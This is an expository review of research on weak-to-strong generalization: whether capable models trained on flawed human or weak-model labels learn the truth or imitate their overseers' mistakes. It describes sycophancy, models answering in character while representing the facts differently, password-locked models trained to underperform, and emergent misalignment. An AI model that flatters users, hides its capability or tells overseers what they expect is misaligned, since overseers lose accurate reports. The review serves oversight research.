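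A supervisor might give a good answer 90% of the time and a bad one 10% of the time. Its student might have "answer well" and "answer badly" among its hypotheses, but not the mixture of the two. If each hypothesis allows for slips on 1% of questions, encoding the supervisor's answers takes about 0.68 bits per label under "answer well" and about 5.98 under "answer badly". After a few labels, the student is therefore almost certain to answer well. The mixture would take only 0.47 bits, but the student cannot choose it. Similarly, someone who knows English can learn from a textbook full of typos without learning the misspellings.

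A larger model can't necessarily imitate its weak supervisor exactly. Exact imitation can take far more capacity than the supervisor itself needed, much as a computer has to be considerably more powerful than an old games console to emulate it faithfully.

This explanation implies that the improvement will not last. A strong enough student will eventually have a hypothesis that describes its supervisor, and will have it sooner if its pretraining data included text by the supervisor or by others like it, as is usually the case when the supervisor is a person. A large language model probably has the hypothesis "answer like a hurried reader who trusts confident prose." It may well lack one for a particular overseer, in which case it would copy only the usual mistakes of the most similar type of person it has learned about.

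*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) makes a similar argument without Bayesian terms. In its analysis, a student improves when it cannot fit the supervisor's mistakes without making additional errors. Suppose a network treats ten similar questions alike. If the supervisor gets one wrong, copying that mistake would make the student disagree with the other nine labels, so it fits the labels best by answering all ten correctly. If the supervisor gets nine wrong, the student will get all ten wrong. A student could therefore easily correct an overseer's careless slips, which would mostly be isolated, but not a misconception about a whole topic.

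### Stopping before the student learns the errors

Several papers attribute the improvement to limits on training rather than limits on what the student can represent. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) studies a supervisor trained by ridge regression on noisy data. If the supervisor's penalty was too small, it fitted some of the noise, and a student with a suitable penalty can remove part of that noise. If the supervisor's penalty was already at or above the best value, an ordinary ridge student can never beat it. Applied to people, this would mean that a student can improve on an overseer who reads too much into a few cases, but not on one who relies on too simple a rule, such as judging code by how tidy it looks.

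A limit on the number of labels can have the same effect. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the student has the same features as its supervisor, no penalty, and as much training time as it needs, but it can still outperform the supervisor if the number of labels is within a certain range. With fewer labels it learns too little of the truth, and with more it learns the supervisor's errors as well. The paper compares this with language model experiments by Busbridge and colleagues (2025), in which adding more teacher-labelled examples eventually eliminated the student's advantage, even when the student was much larger than the teacher.

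Stopping early works similarly. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses small image classifiers. The supervisor can recognize easy features, such as a dog's face, but has to guess when a picture shows only a hard one, such as the tail. The student learns from pictures with both that tails also indicate dogs, and can then label the pictures on which the supervisor guessed. With plenty of data, the student's error gets close to zero early in training. When training continued until the student fitted every label, its error rose to about the supervisor's level. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) proves a related result for linear regression, in which a student that stops early filters out noise in the patterns it has hardly begun to learn.

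These limits help only if the student learns the truth before the errors. That order is plausible when the errors are noise or guesses, but less so when a human oversees a pretrained model, because human mistakes follow patterns that the model may represent as strongly as the truth. In the ridge example, the student needed only one label to learn an error feature with a scale of 10, so there would have been no good moment to stop.

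### What pretraining contributes

In the most recent theory it is pretraining that lets the student improve. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study a task so hard that a student with random starting weights fails even on correct labels. Pretraining starts the student near the truth. From there, training pulls it closer, while the supervisor's systematic errors may push it away. If $r$ is the student's distance from the truth, $\mu$ the strength of the pull and $\phi$ a limit on the push, the expected progress is proportional to at least

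$$\mu r^2 - \phi r,$$

which is positive only while $r$ is greater than $\phi/\mu$. The student therefore improves at first and then levels off at a distance that depends on how biased its supervisor is. Random mistakes average out, but systematic ones, which human overseers are likely to make, do not.

Yao and his co-authors also tested hundreds of checkpoints saved during the pretraining of two families of language models, Pythia and OLMo. Only the later checkpoints improved on their supervisors, which supports the optimists' view that students draw on what they already know. But later checkpoints are presumably also better at predicting people, and an experiment with weak models as supervisors cannot measure how much that would reduce the improvement under human supervisors.

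Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study a student whose pretraining has already narrowed the search to a small group of features. The student learns from the weak labels which combination of them to use. They connect this with the suggestion by Burns and colleagues that fine-tuning makes existing knowledge more salient. They also prove that the student keeps its other abilities. Their guarantee on the task itself is more modest. It requires a supervisor that is already close to correct, and the supervisor's errors limit how close to the right feature the student is guaranteed to get.

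Moniri and Hassani propose a more hopeful model, in which each task has an easy part specific to it and a hard part shared with many other tasks. In their illustration, holding a conversation in an unfamiliar language takes vocabulary and grammar, which are easy to teach, and logical reasoning, which is hard to teach. The supervisor teaches the easy part, and the student already has the hard part from pretraining. A human overseer could help a superhuman model in the same way, without understanding the hard part. But the proof covers only a single step of training, and they warn that too much training on the supervisor's labels can make the student forget what it already knew.

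None of these models includes a student that already has a representation of its supervisor. The closest is another result by Moniri and Hassani, in which pretraining has made one direction easier for the student to use than any other. The benefit over ordinary ridge regression is proportional to $\zeta^2$, where $\zeta$ is the correlation between that direction and the truth. They interpret this direction as something useful the student learned about the task in pretraining. In a language model, it might equally be what people generally believe. Then $\zeta$ would be the correlation between human opinion and the truth, which is high on questions people can judge but could be close to zero on those where they most need the student's help.

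## Experiments that make the supervisor easy to copy

The theory barely covers a student that can already predict its supervisor, but Burns and colleagues built rough approximations of one. An appendix to their paper reports three sets of experiments that vary how easily a student can copy its supervisor's mistakes. The idea is that if two strong models are equally good at a task, the one better at imitating the supervisor's labels should generalize worse. The researchers tested this indirectly, by changing the labels and prompts rather than the student's pretraining.

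### Supervisors that use part of the student's information

One set of experiments used SciQ, a collection of science questions. The student's task is to classify proposed answers as correct or incorrect. The researchers ran the questions through a mid-sized model from the GPT-4 family and recorded its internal activity on each one as a list of numbers, or features. They trained only linear probes on these features. A student probe could use all the features, while a supervisor probe could use only the first $k$, with $k$ between 10 and 1,000. The student can therefore copy any supervisor exactly by using the supervisor's weights on the first $k$ features and zero on the rest.

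The supervisors learned from correct answers to 10,000 questions and then labelled another 13,000. Their accuracy rose from about 58% with 10 features to about 85% with 1,000. Students trained on these labels barely improved on their supervisors, and agreed with them much more often than the supervisors were right. We would expect this from the misfit theorem. Agreement still fell short of 100%, probably because the labels were limited and training mildly penalized large weights.

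For comparison, the researchers reversed a random selection of the correct answers to make labels exactly as accurate as each supervisor's. This time the students became much more accurate than their labels, since random reversals have no pattern to copy.

Random errors still increase the number of labels a learner needs. By a standard result in learning theory, reversing a share $q$ of the labels at random multiplies the number needed by roughly $1/(1-2q)^2$. That factor is about 3 at 80% accuracy and about 40 at 58%, so 13,000 labels at 58% accuracy are equivalent to only a little over 300 correct ones.

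The researchers also combined the two kinds of error. They took the labels from the 300-feature supervisor, which was about 80% accurate, and reversed up to a tenth of them at random. Reversing a tenth lowers the labels' accuracy to about 74%. The students removed the random errors but kept the systematic ones, so they recovered roughly the original supervisor's accuracy but did not exceed it.

This complicates the use of PGR as a test for human simulators. Human labels contain careless slips as well as misconceptions. A student that filtered out the slips but copied every misconception would outperform its labels and have a positive PGR. If the ceiling in the last example were 90%, a student that went from 74% to 80% would have a PGR of nearly 0.4, although it had learned only how its supervisor answers without careless slips.

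Hiding a supervisor's habits with noise doesn't seem to work either. When Burns and colleagues added random errors to the labels of ordinary weak supervisors, the students imitated those supervisors less well early in training but did not end up more accurate.

### Equally accurate labels with different mistakes

Linear probes are close to the simple students in the theory, so it matters whether fine-tuned language models behave in the same way. For three of the language tasks, the researchers made several sets of labels with the same error rate as a small supervising model. They started with correct labels and reversed some of them, choosing which ones in five ways:

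- at random
- the questions with the longest prompts
- the questions with the shortest prompts
- the questions on which the ceiling model was least confident
- the questions that the ceiling model answered correctly with the most confidence

The small model's own labels were a sixth set. All six sets were equally accurate, but PGR varied widely between them. A supervisor's accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of how much a student will gain from its labels. Li and Cai prove a similar result for linear students that learn from several supervisors at once. Weighting the supervisors to make their combined labels as accurate as possible can be arbitrarily worse for the student than the best weighting. That weighting may give almost no weight to a supervisor whose large errors the student would have filtered out.

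Students trained on the small model's labels often improved for a while and then began to learn its mistakes. Students trained on labels that were wrong on the longest prompts learned the mistakes much faster, while those trained on labels with random errors often kept improving until the end of training.

The result for long prompts bears on the optimists' argument that copying a supervisor takes extra work. To match those labels, a student has to find the correct answer and then reverse it if the prompt is long, which is only a little more work than just answering. Suppose a length cutoff takes 10 bits to specify and the supervisor gets 20% of labels wrong. Knowing which labels are wrong saves 0.72 bits per label, so the savings exceed those 10 bits after about 14 labels. A real network would need more labels than that, but extra work keeps a student from copying the supervisor's errors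 only if there is a lot of it.

The label set with errors on the ceiling model's most confident answers is presumably the adversarial one that Burns and colleagues wanted to include, since its labels contradict the student exactly where it has most reason to be sure. A superhuman model could face something similar if it had worked out an answer that people confidently reject. But all five artificial patterns are much neater than human error. Burns and colleagues warn that it is trivial to pick errors from which a student generalizes well, such as random ones, and that these are very unlike the errors that matter.

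### How the confidence loss works

The confidence loss was the most successful method in the paper on language tasks, and Burns and colleagues included it in these tests. Let $f(x)$ be the probability that the student gives to the answer "yes" on question $x$, and $f_w(x)$ the weak supervisor's probability, which serves as the label. Plain training minimizes the cross-entropy between them, written CE, which is smallest when the two match. The confidence loss adds a second target:

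$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}\big(f(x), f_w(x)\big) + \alpha\,\text{CE}\big(f(x), \hat f_t(x)\big).$$

Here $\hat f_t(x)$ is the student's current answer $f(x)$, rounded to 1 if it is above a threshold $t$ and to 0 otherwise. The researchers adjusted $t$ so that half the examples in each batch were rounded to 1, because half of the correct answers in these datasets are "yes". Over the first fifth of training, the weight $\alpha$ rose from 0 to 0.75 for the largest students and to 0.5 for the rest.

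The two terms together amount to training the student on a blended label, $(1-\alpha)f_w(x) + \alpha \hat f_t(x)$. Suppose the student gives "yes" a probability of 0.8, the supervisor gives it 0.3, and the threshold is 0.5. Plain training pulls the student towards 0.3, which would reverse its answer. With $\alpha = 0.75$ the blended label is

$$0.25 \times 0.3 + 0.75 \times 1 = 0.825,$$

so the student keeps its answer and becomes slightly surer of it. With $\alpha = 0.5$ the blended label is 0.65, and the student becomes less sure but still answers "yes".

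The confidence loss does not depend on whether the student or the supervisor is right. It preserves whatever confident disagreements the student has when $\alpha$ becomes large, so it helps if the student has learned the task by then but not yet the supervisor's mistakes. Students in the language experiments often learned in that order. For wide gaps in model size, stopping at the ideal moment would have added about 15 points of PGR with plain training but only about 5 with the confidence loss, so there was less late copying to avoid with the confidence loss. In a handful of the most successful cases, students matched the ground truth more often than they matched the supervisor's labels.

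The benefit of the confidence loss depends heavily on model size. Smaller students did slightly worse with it than with plain training, and it sometimes reduced performance when student and supervisor were close in size. In EleutherAI's experiments with an eight-billion-parameter student, it beat plain training on 16 of 21 datasets, but the average improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.135). EleutherAI estimates that Burns and colleagues' results show little effect at that scale. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) found a slight improvement with GPT-2 models and a smaller $\alpha$ of 0.2. The evidence for a large effect therefore comes mostly from OpenAI's largest students.

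### Putting the supervisor's answer in the prompt

In the most extreme experiment, the researchers added two sentences to the end of every prompt: "I think this is correct. What do you think?" If the weak supervisor had judged the answer incorrect, the prompt had "incorrect" in place of "correct". To imitate the supervisor, the student only had to repeat a word that was in front of it. The average PGR collapsed:

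| Training | Original tasks | Supervisor's answer in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | About 0.2 | 0.002 ± 0.003 |
| With the confidence loss | About 0.8 | 0.046 ± 0.108 |

Plain training recovered essentially nothing. The confidence loss did better on several of the nine tasks, but its average is less than half the uncertainty around it.

The better method lost far more, and the way $\alpha$ rises may explain why. Early in training $\alpha$ is close to zero, so the student mainly follows the weak labels, and it can probably learn to repeat a word from the prompt within a few steps. By the time the second term carries much weight, the student's answers would already match the supervisor's. In the example above, a student that had learned to copy would give "yes" a probability of 0.3, which rounds to 0. The blended label would then be $0.25 \times 0.3 = 0.075$, and training would make the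 student more confident in the supervisor's mistake than the supervisor was. Burns and colleagues did not test this explanation. One test would be to give $\alpha$ its full value from the first step, so that the student's initial answers had a chance to survive.

These figures should not be read as a forecast for human supervision, because the test prompts also contained the supervisor's answer, which a human simulator would have to predict. That answer is legitimate evidence, since a student that is unsure should give some weight to a supervisor that is usually right. But a student that weighed it sensibly would have kept its own answer when it had good grounds to, and its PGR would have been well above zero. A PGR this close to zero means that the plainly trained students gained almost nothing from what they knew.

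### Later experiments on copying

Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) varied the ease of copying less directly in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, though they also put the answer to be copied in the prompt. They gave a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model one-digit addition problems with a user's proposed answer, and the model had to say whether the answer was right. In reinforcement learning, the model earned 1 point for rejecting a wrong answer and between 0.5 and 1.5 points for accepting it, depending on how suggestible the imaginary evaluator was.

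The model's rate of false agreement was 47% before this training and 48% after it. The lack of change is unsurprising if the evaluators' suggestibility was spread evenly over the range, because accepting and rejecting a wrong answer would then earn the same reward on average. The experiment therefore shows flawed feedback failing to remove a habit of agreement, but is weaker evidence that such feedback would create one. When the training prompts described how suggestible the evaluator was and the test prompts described a strict evaluator, the rate fell to 22%. The results varied a great deal, and three of the nine training runs failed to break the habit.

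Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, asked whether a student gains less from a supervisor whose mistakes resemble its own. They used 12 pairs of openly available models on 15 language tasks, with the confidence loss. Before training, they measured how far each pair agreed beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. For example, if a supervisor is right on 70% of two-option questions and a student on 75%, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on 60%. If they actually agree on 80%, they have covered half of the distance from 60% to full agreement, and their similarity is 0.5. (The real measure also uses the models' probabilities.)

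Similarity had a correlation of −0.85 with the gain from training. After the researchers controlled for the gap in accuracy between supervisor and student, the correlation was −0.35, so similarity accounts for only about an eighth of the variation that the gap leaves unexplained. The negative correlation is consistent with the argument about imitation, but Goel and colleagues stress that they have not established causation. Sharing a supervisor's mistakes at the outset is also different from being able to predict them.

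In the same experiments, Goel and colleagues also looked at the questions that the supervisor got wrong but that the same student model got right when trained on correct answers. Students trained on the weak labels got 72% of these questions right, so they repeated about 28% of the supervisor's avoidable mistakes. A few of these errors may have had other causes. Students therefore copy ordinary small supervisors a little but far from completely, which puts these supervisors some distance from both extremes in Burns and colleagues' tests.

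Copying can also get worse when the supervisor learned from a different mix of cases than the one it labels. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) considers supervisors that rely on a shortcut, such as telling cows from camels partly by a pasture or desert background. Its theory covers linear students, and its experiments with image classifiers support the theory. If unusual pictures, such as a cow in a desert, are as common in the student's data as they were in the supervisor's, a student with enough labels always improves on its supervisor. It improves more when the two models represent the background differently. If the proportions don't match, the student may fail to improve even with unlimited labels, and the gain tends to shrink with the square of the mismatch.

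Human overseers of a superhuman system would probably face such a mismatch. People learn to judge code from other people's code, where tidiness is a fairly good sign of quality. If a very capable model can make broken code as tidy as working code, the shortcut will fail much more often on the model's code than on the code its overseers learned from.

Training a student to imitate one weak model does not seem to force it to imitate another. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained strong models to answer like a much weaker one unless the prompt contained a password. When they then fine-tuned these models on a different weak model's answers, the students outperformed that model but did not reach their own full ability.

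### Between a small model and a visible answer

People are probably easier for a pretrained student to copy than a small network is, and harder to copy than a word in the prompt. If so, the PGR with human labels on tasks like these would fall between the table's two columns, which means between 0 and 0.2 for plain training and between about 0.05 and 0.8 for training with the confidence loss. Plain training recovers little even with a small network as supervisor, so the uncertainty is mainly about methods that look successful. The same uncertainty applies to the methods with which Claude agents reached a PGR of 0.97, because their supervisor was also a small model.

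Where human supervision falls in the range depends on how accurately the student can predict the overseer. Copying the overseer fits the labels better than answering correctly only if the student's predictions match the labels more often than the correct answers do. In the experiment with visible answers, the predictions matched every time, but the studies of digital twins suggest that models predict individuals much less accurately.

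Researchers could fill in the range by replacing the supervisor's answer in each prompt with a guess that matches it 70%, 80%, 90% or 95% of the time. This would let them control how easily students can predict the supervisor. The two definitions of salience imply different results. If the ridge model is right, PGR should fall gradually as the guesses improve. If students either answer correctly or copy, depending on which takes fewer bits, PGR should hold steady until the guesses match the labels more often than the truth does, and then drop sharply. In the second case, students could generalize well from a small supervisor but still copy human supervisors who were only slightly easier to predict.

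## Whether models settle on what people would say

In the experiments that put the supervisor's answer in the prompt, the training labels always matched that answer, so training rewarded copying. Other researchers have instead tested, without training labels, whether a person's opinion or the truth is more prominent in a pretrained network's internal activity. If the opinion is more prominent, a model fine-tuned on that person's labels should learn it sooner than the truth.

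### Probes that found a character's opinion

Collin Burns, later the first author of the weak-to-strong paper, and three colleagues had proposed a way to find out what a language model knows without using any correct answers. Their method, *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), turns each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". A linear probe reads the network's activity on each text and outputs the probability that the text is true, $p^+$ for the "yes" version and $p^-$ for the "no" version. Training adjusts the probe to minimize

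$$[p^+ - (1-p^-)]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second is small when the probe is confident. CCS was designed in the hope that little inside a network besides its knowledge would meet both conditions.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can achieve zero CCS loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of a question. For example, a probe could output $p^+ = 1$ and $p^- = 0$ for questions with an even number of letters, and the reverse for the rest. Its outputs would be consistent and confident, so its loss would be zero. They also proved that flipping both of a probe's probabilities, on any set of questions, leaves the loss unchanged (after a small correction to the second term). So flipping a truth probe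 wherever one person is wrong turns it into a probe for that person's opinion, and the CCS loss doesn't favor either probe.

The theorems show only that such probes exist. To see which probes training produces, the researchers used Chinchilla, a pretrained model with 70 billion parameters, and two smaller T5 models. Besides CCS, they tried k-means clustering and principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the network's activity varies most. Neither of these methods uses consistency, but PCA's predictions largely agreed with those of CCS.

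In the first experiment, each prompt contained a film review and ended with an irrelevant word, either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. On Chinchilla, the probes' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50%, which is chance. PCA, k-means and many of the CCS probes sorted the prompts by their last word instead.

The researchers then replaced the random word with an opinion. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies, and it said she thought the review was positive or negative, again chosen at random. All three methods now predicted Alice's opinion accurately and failed to predict the real sentiment. The network still represented the real sentiment. Positive and negative reviews formed smaller groups within the two large clusters for Alice's opinion, and an ordinary probe trained on correct labels could predict the sentiment.

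In another experiment, Alice gave no opinion on the question. The prompt showed her sorting short texts by topic and giving the wrong answer whenever a text was about a company, because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes predicted the wrong answer Alice would give. The probes differed only in their random starting weights. PCA and k-means mostly found the correct topic, although Alice's view also formed a visible grouping.

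Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge a simpler explanation for the stated-opinion result, which is that the probes may have registered only whether the word "positive" or "negative" at the end of the prompt matched the one in Alice's sentence. Word matching cannot explain the inferred-opinion result, so that experiment is better evidence that a probe can find a model of a person. But the question in its prompt was what "Alice says", so a network that predicts text well should predict her wrong answer, and the probe may have been detecting which continuation was more likely.

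PCA also gives a rough measure of salience, because it finds strong patterns, which students learn most fully in the theory of Xue and colleagues. Alice's opinion was a stronger pattern than the truth when the prompt stated her opinion, but apparently a weaker one when the network had to infer it. Prompts in ordinary fine-tuning do not mention the labeller's opinion, so the second result is the better guide, and it only partly supports the worry about human simulators.

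Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, ran similar tests on Llama 3.1 8B with more methods, including probes trained on correct answers to a much easier task. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy when the prompt for a mathematics problem included a randomly chosen answer attributed to a professor. Superficial changes to the text had much less effect than the professor's opinion. Extra punctuation changed most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense changed it by less than 2.

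They also used political statements that fact-checkers had rated. With a prompt to identify the factually correct statements, nearly every method's answers matched political leaning better than factual accuracy. This may partly be because a model of this size probably lacks the information to judge whether many such claims are true, but can easily identify which side would make them.

### Models trained to be wrong for Bob

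Even if a character's opinion is the most prominent thing in the network, the correct answer may still be recoverable. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) tested this by fine-tuning models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic error when it contained the name Bob. In the addition task, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. In the sentiment task, he calls a review positive if it contains any word from a list of 2,000 positive words. Fine-tuning eight pretrained models on each of 12 datasets produced 96 quirky models.

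The researchers then trained linear probes on Alice's prompts and applied them to Bob's. The model answers correctly on Alice's prompts, so a probe could learn to predict either the truth or the model's output, which differ on Bob's prompts. Probes on the middle layers usually still matched the correct answer when the model gave Bob's. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between untruthful and truthful contexts, in a measure modelled on PGR. It still recovered 75% when trained only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's.

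In later layers, some probes followed the model's output instead. This would make sense if the network first works out the answer and then adjusts it to the speaker. Probes trained on Bob's answers did not follow the output when the researchers applied them to Alice's prompts. The network therefore seems to represent both answers whoever is speaking, as the small arithmetic networks of Joshi and colleagues did.

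These results seem to be the opposite of Farquhar's because the two experiments measured different things. Mallen and colleagues showed that a probe can find the correct answer after learning from correct labels on questions that people can check. Farquhar and colleagues showed which answer stands out without such labels. Mallen and colleagues' own tests without labels fit this explanation. CCS recovered 54% of the gap on Bob's hard questions when it was trained on Alice's easy prompts. Training it on both characters' prompts reduced this to 15%, because the correct answer was still in the network but no longer stood out.

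Fine-tuning on an overseer's labels is between these two cases. The student does get labels, and most of them are correct, so training on them favours giving true answers as well as imitating the overseer.

Quirky models were also rewarded for correct answers in half of their training, which encouraged them to keep the correct answer available. A real student would get no such reward on a kind of code that its overseer always judges wrongly. Heavier training may also remove some of the knowledge, since the best method's recovery fell from 76% to 69% when the researchers updated all of the model's parameters instead of a small added set. On the other hand, the models had trouble learning some of Bob's errors at all. On questions about which city is a regional capital, they still answered almost as well for Bob as for Alice.

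### Popular misconceptions

A model may say what people would say even when the prompt contains no character. For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a false belief. They called a model's false answer an *imitative falsehood* if it was likely under the training text, so a model that predicted the text better would be more prone to give it. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of GPT-3 replied that you will have seven years of bad luck, while the smallest replied only that you smash a mirror.

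The best model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a human participant who could search the web. Within each family, larger models were generally less truthful. In one family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size. This pattern is expected if better predictors of human text copy more human mistakes.

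Part of the trend comes from how the researchers built and scored the test. They selected 437 of the questions by trying candidates on the largest GPT-3 and discarding any it consistently answered correctly, which makes that model look worse. They also counted "no comment" and irrelevant truths as truthful, which favours small models that give uninformative answers. But larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where they could not evade the question, and did better on similarly worded trivia questions that involved no misconception. So imitation probably caused at least some of the decline.

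These models were continuing text and had not been fine-tuned on a labeller's answers, so the result concerns which kind of writer a pretrained model imitates by default. A prompt can change that. Farquhar and colleagues found that probes on Chinchilla predicted the correct answers to these questions better when the prompt included an instruction to read each question literally and avoid common myths.

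The trend soon stopped holding for the leading models. Lin and colleagues later added results for newer systems from several laboratories, which did better but remained far behind people. In 2023 OpenAI reported that the pretrained GPT-4 did only slightly better on the test than GPT-3.5, and that the version trained with human feedback did much better. The questions and reference answers have been public since 2021, so a recent model may score high partly because it was trained on them.

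Training on human ratings made GPT-4 repeat the misconceptions in TruthfulQA less, even though many people hold them. This is some evidence for the optimistic view that models don't settle on what people would say. GPT-4 likely improved because raters can look up facts such as whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. They can't look up whether a superhuman system's work is correct, so the result is only weak evidence about mistakes that raters can't check.

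### Agreeing with the user

Human ratings have probably also contributed to *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to bend its answers towards the user's views. Raters, and the reward models trained on their choices, tend to score agreement highly. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) traces the research on sycophancy back to Perez and colleagues, who found that larger models more often repeated the answer a user preferred. Sharma and colleagues then found that five chat assistants gave way to users on factual matters and copied their mistakes.

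A sycophantic model follows the user, whereas a human simulator follows the labeller, so sycophancy is not by itself evidence of human simulation. Suppose a user correctly suspects that some tidy code is broken, but the people who labelled the training data would have approved it. A sycophantic model agrees with the user, while a simulator of the labellers answers that the code works. If the user offers no opinion, the sycophantic model can give its own answer, but the simulator still gives the labellers'.

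Under RLHF, a model that predicts what raters will reward may agree with users because raters like agreement, so sycophancy could be a symptom of the instrumental policy in Christiano's wider sense. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found evidence for a different explanation. They took multiple-choice questions that four recent models (two versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5) answered correctly, added a claim in favour of a wrong answer, and varied who made the claim.

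The models often adopted a wrong answer when it came from the user, but they did so far more often when it came from a credible outside source, such as an expert or a reference work. When the user and a more trustworthy source gave different wrong answers, models that changed their answers mostly switched to the source's. The user's opinion influenced the models slightly more than an unspecified third party's did.

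The researchers also varied the audience, telling the models either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both cases. They also told the models in both cases that the score depended only on factual correctness, so a model calculating how to please its audience or its grader had no good reason to defer. The models seem instead to have treated the claim as evidence and given it too much weight. This does not rule out a habit of deferring that raters instilled during training and that no longer depends on who will see the answer.

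Models that deferred less to users also tended to respond less to good evidence. On a mixed set where half of the suggestions were correct, Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and a trustworthy source's 27% of the time. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%. Shapira and colleagues removed a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy from openly available models, and the models also became less responsive to corrections from reliable sources.

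This explanation also covers some of the copying results. Burns and colleagues' student models recovered almost none of the performance gap when the prompt included the supervisor's answer, and Farquhar's probes followed Alice's opinion when the prompt included it. In both cases the network may have been responding to testimony, which doesn't require modeling how the person thinks.

Agreement can also have several causes that look alike in a model's replies. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) compared three proposed kinds of sycophancy in 948 situations involving social pressure. A classifier given only the models' replies identified the kind correctly 58% of the time, but a linear classifier given the activity in the middle and later layers could separate all three perfectly. A high rate of agreement is therefore not enough to tell whether a model is simulating anyone.

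### Old names for birds

An experiment with no opinions in the prompt gives stronger evidence that training can select a human source. In late 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to give outdated names for bird species. The models then answered unrelated questions as if they were living in the nineteenth century, for example by describing the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. They had apparently learned what sort of person would use those names, and answered as that person would.

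*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) offers a way to describe this. It treats a pretrained model as a mixture over the hidden states of possible authors, including their beliefs and goals. If $z$ stands for the kind of author, the model's prediction is

$$p(\text{text}\mid\text{context}) = \sum_z p(z\mid\text{context})\;p(\text{text}\mid z,\text{context}).$$

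On this picture, fine-tuning can change the answers on every subject at once by changing which values of $z$ are probable.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one author in 10,000 is from the nineteenth century, that such an author uses the old name for a bird 90% of the time, and that a modern author uses it 1% of the time. Each old name then multiplies the odds of a nineteenth-century author by 90, so three names raise them from 1 in 10,000 to about 73 to 1. Each name provides about 6.5 bits of evidence. In the earlier example of an overseer whose type explained a third of the uncertainty about errors, each label provided about 0.24 bits. Identifying an overseer from yes-or-no labels would therefore take many more examples, though still only hundreds.

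A modern writer who uses old names only for birds would fit the training data as well as a nineteenth-century writer would. The models still generalized to telegraphs, presumably because pretraining had made the nineteenth-century writer more plausible. This supports the premise that fine-tuning reuses a model of a person when the network already has one. It also fits the account by Marks and colleagues, in which training examples select a character.

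The bird-names result does not show that a model in a weak-to-strong experiment would learn to imitate a character rather than answer correctly. Every bird name in the training data was old, so "answer as a modern expert would" did not fit the data at all. An overseer who is right 80% of the time produces labels that fit "answer correctly" fairly well, so the student has a strong alternative to imitation that the bird-names models lacked.

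### Knowing better and answering in character

A model that answers like a Victorian might represent Victorian beliefs as true, or it might be playing a part. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested this in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, using historical figures and invented people from the same periods. They had Llama 3.3 70B adopt each character and used truth probes to score false statements the character would have believed, such as Darwin's belief that a luminous ether transmits light. A score of 0 is the average for false statements, and 1 is the average for true ones. They also inserted such statements into the conversation as the model's own replies and challenged it by saying that many experts disagreed.

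| Training | Shift of the false statements towards "true" | Defended when challenged |
|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% |

Open Character Training is a longer procedure based on a written account of the character's outlook. Emergent misalignment is the broader malice that can follow training on insecure code or, in this case, bad medical advice. The emergent misalignment row uses different statements from the other rows, and the shift shown is for those that deny historical atrocities or endorse the people behind them.

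After training on 300 answers, the model gave the character's identity as its own 98% of the time, but its internal representation of the facts hardly changed. When challenged, it often withdrew the false claim while staying in character. This is good evidence that a model can represent the facts accurately and still answer as someone else would. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that this kind of training selects a character the model already contains, whereas emergent misalignment changes the model's outlook. If so, brief fine-tuning on human labels might produce a human simulator with its knowledge intact, but longer or different training might alter that knowledge too.

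However, truth probes may not measure belief. Sturgeon and colleagues note that theirs could be tracking how coherent or likely a statement is. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found that such probes can reverse. They gave Gemma 3 27B a prewritten conversation in which an AI system talks about chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. By the end, false answers about the conversation's topic scored as more factual than true ones, while scores for basic science facts stayed about the same.

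The researchers had tried to keep the probe from simply reading the expected reply by training it on prompts that told the model to give opposite answers. A story that the prompt clearly presented as science fiction had a much weaker effect. Either the model's own view had shifted, or the probe had been reading what counts as correct in the current conversation. Either way, a probe could fail on the questions where a model has taken on someone else's view.

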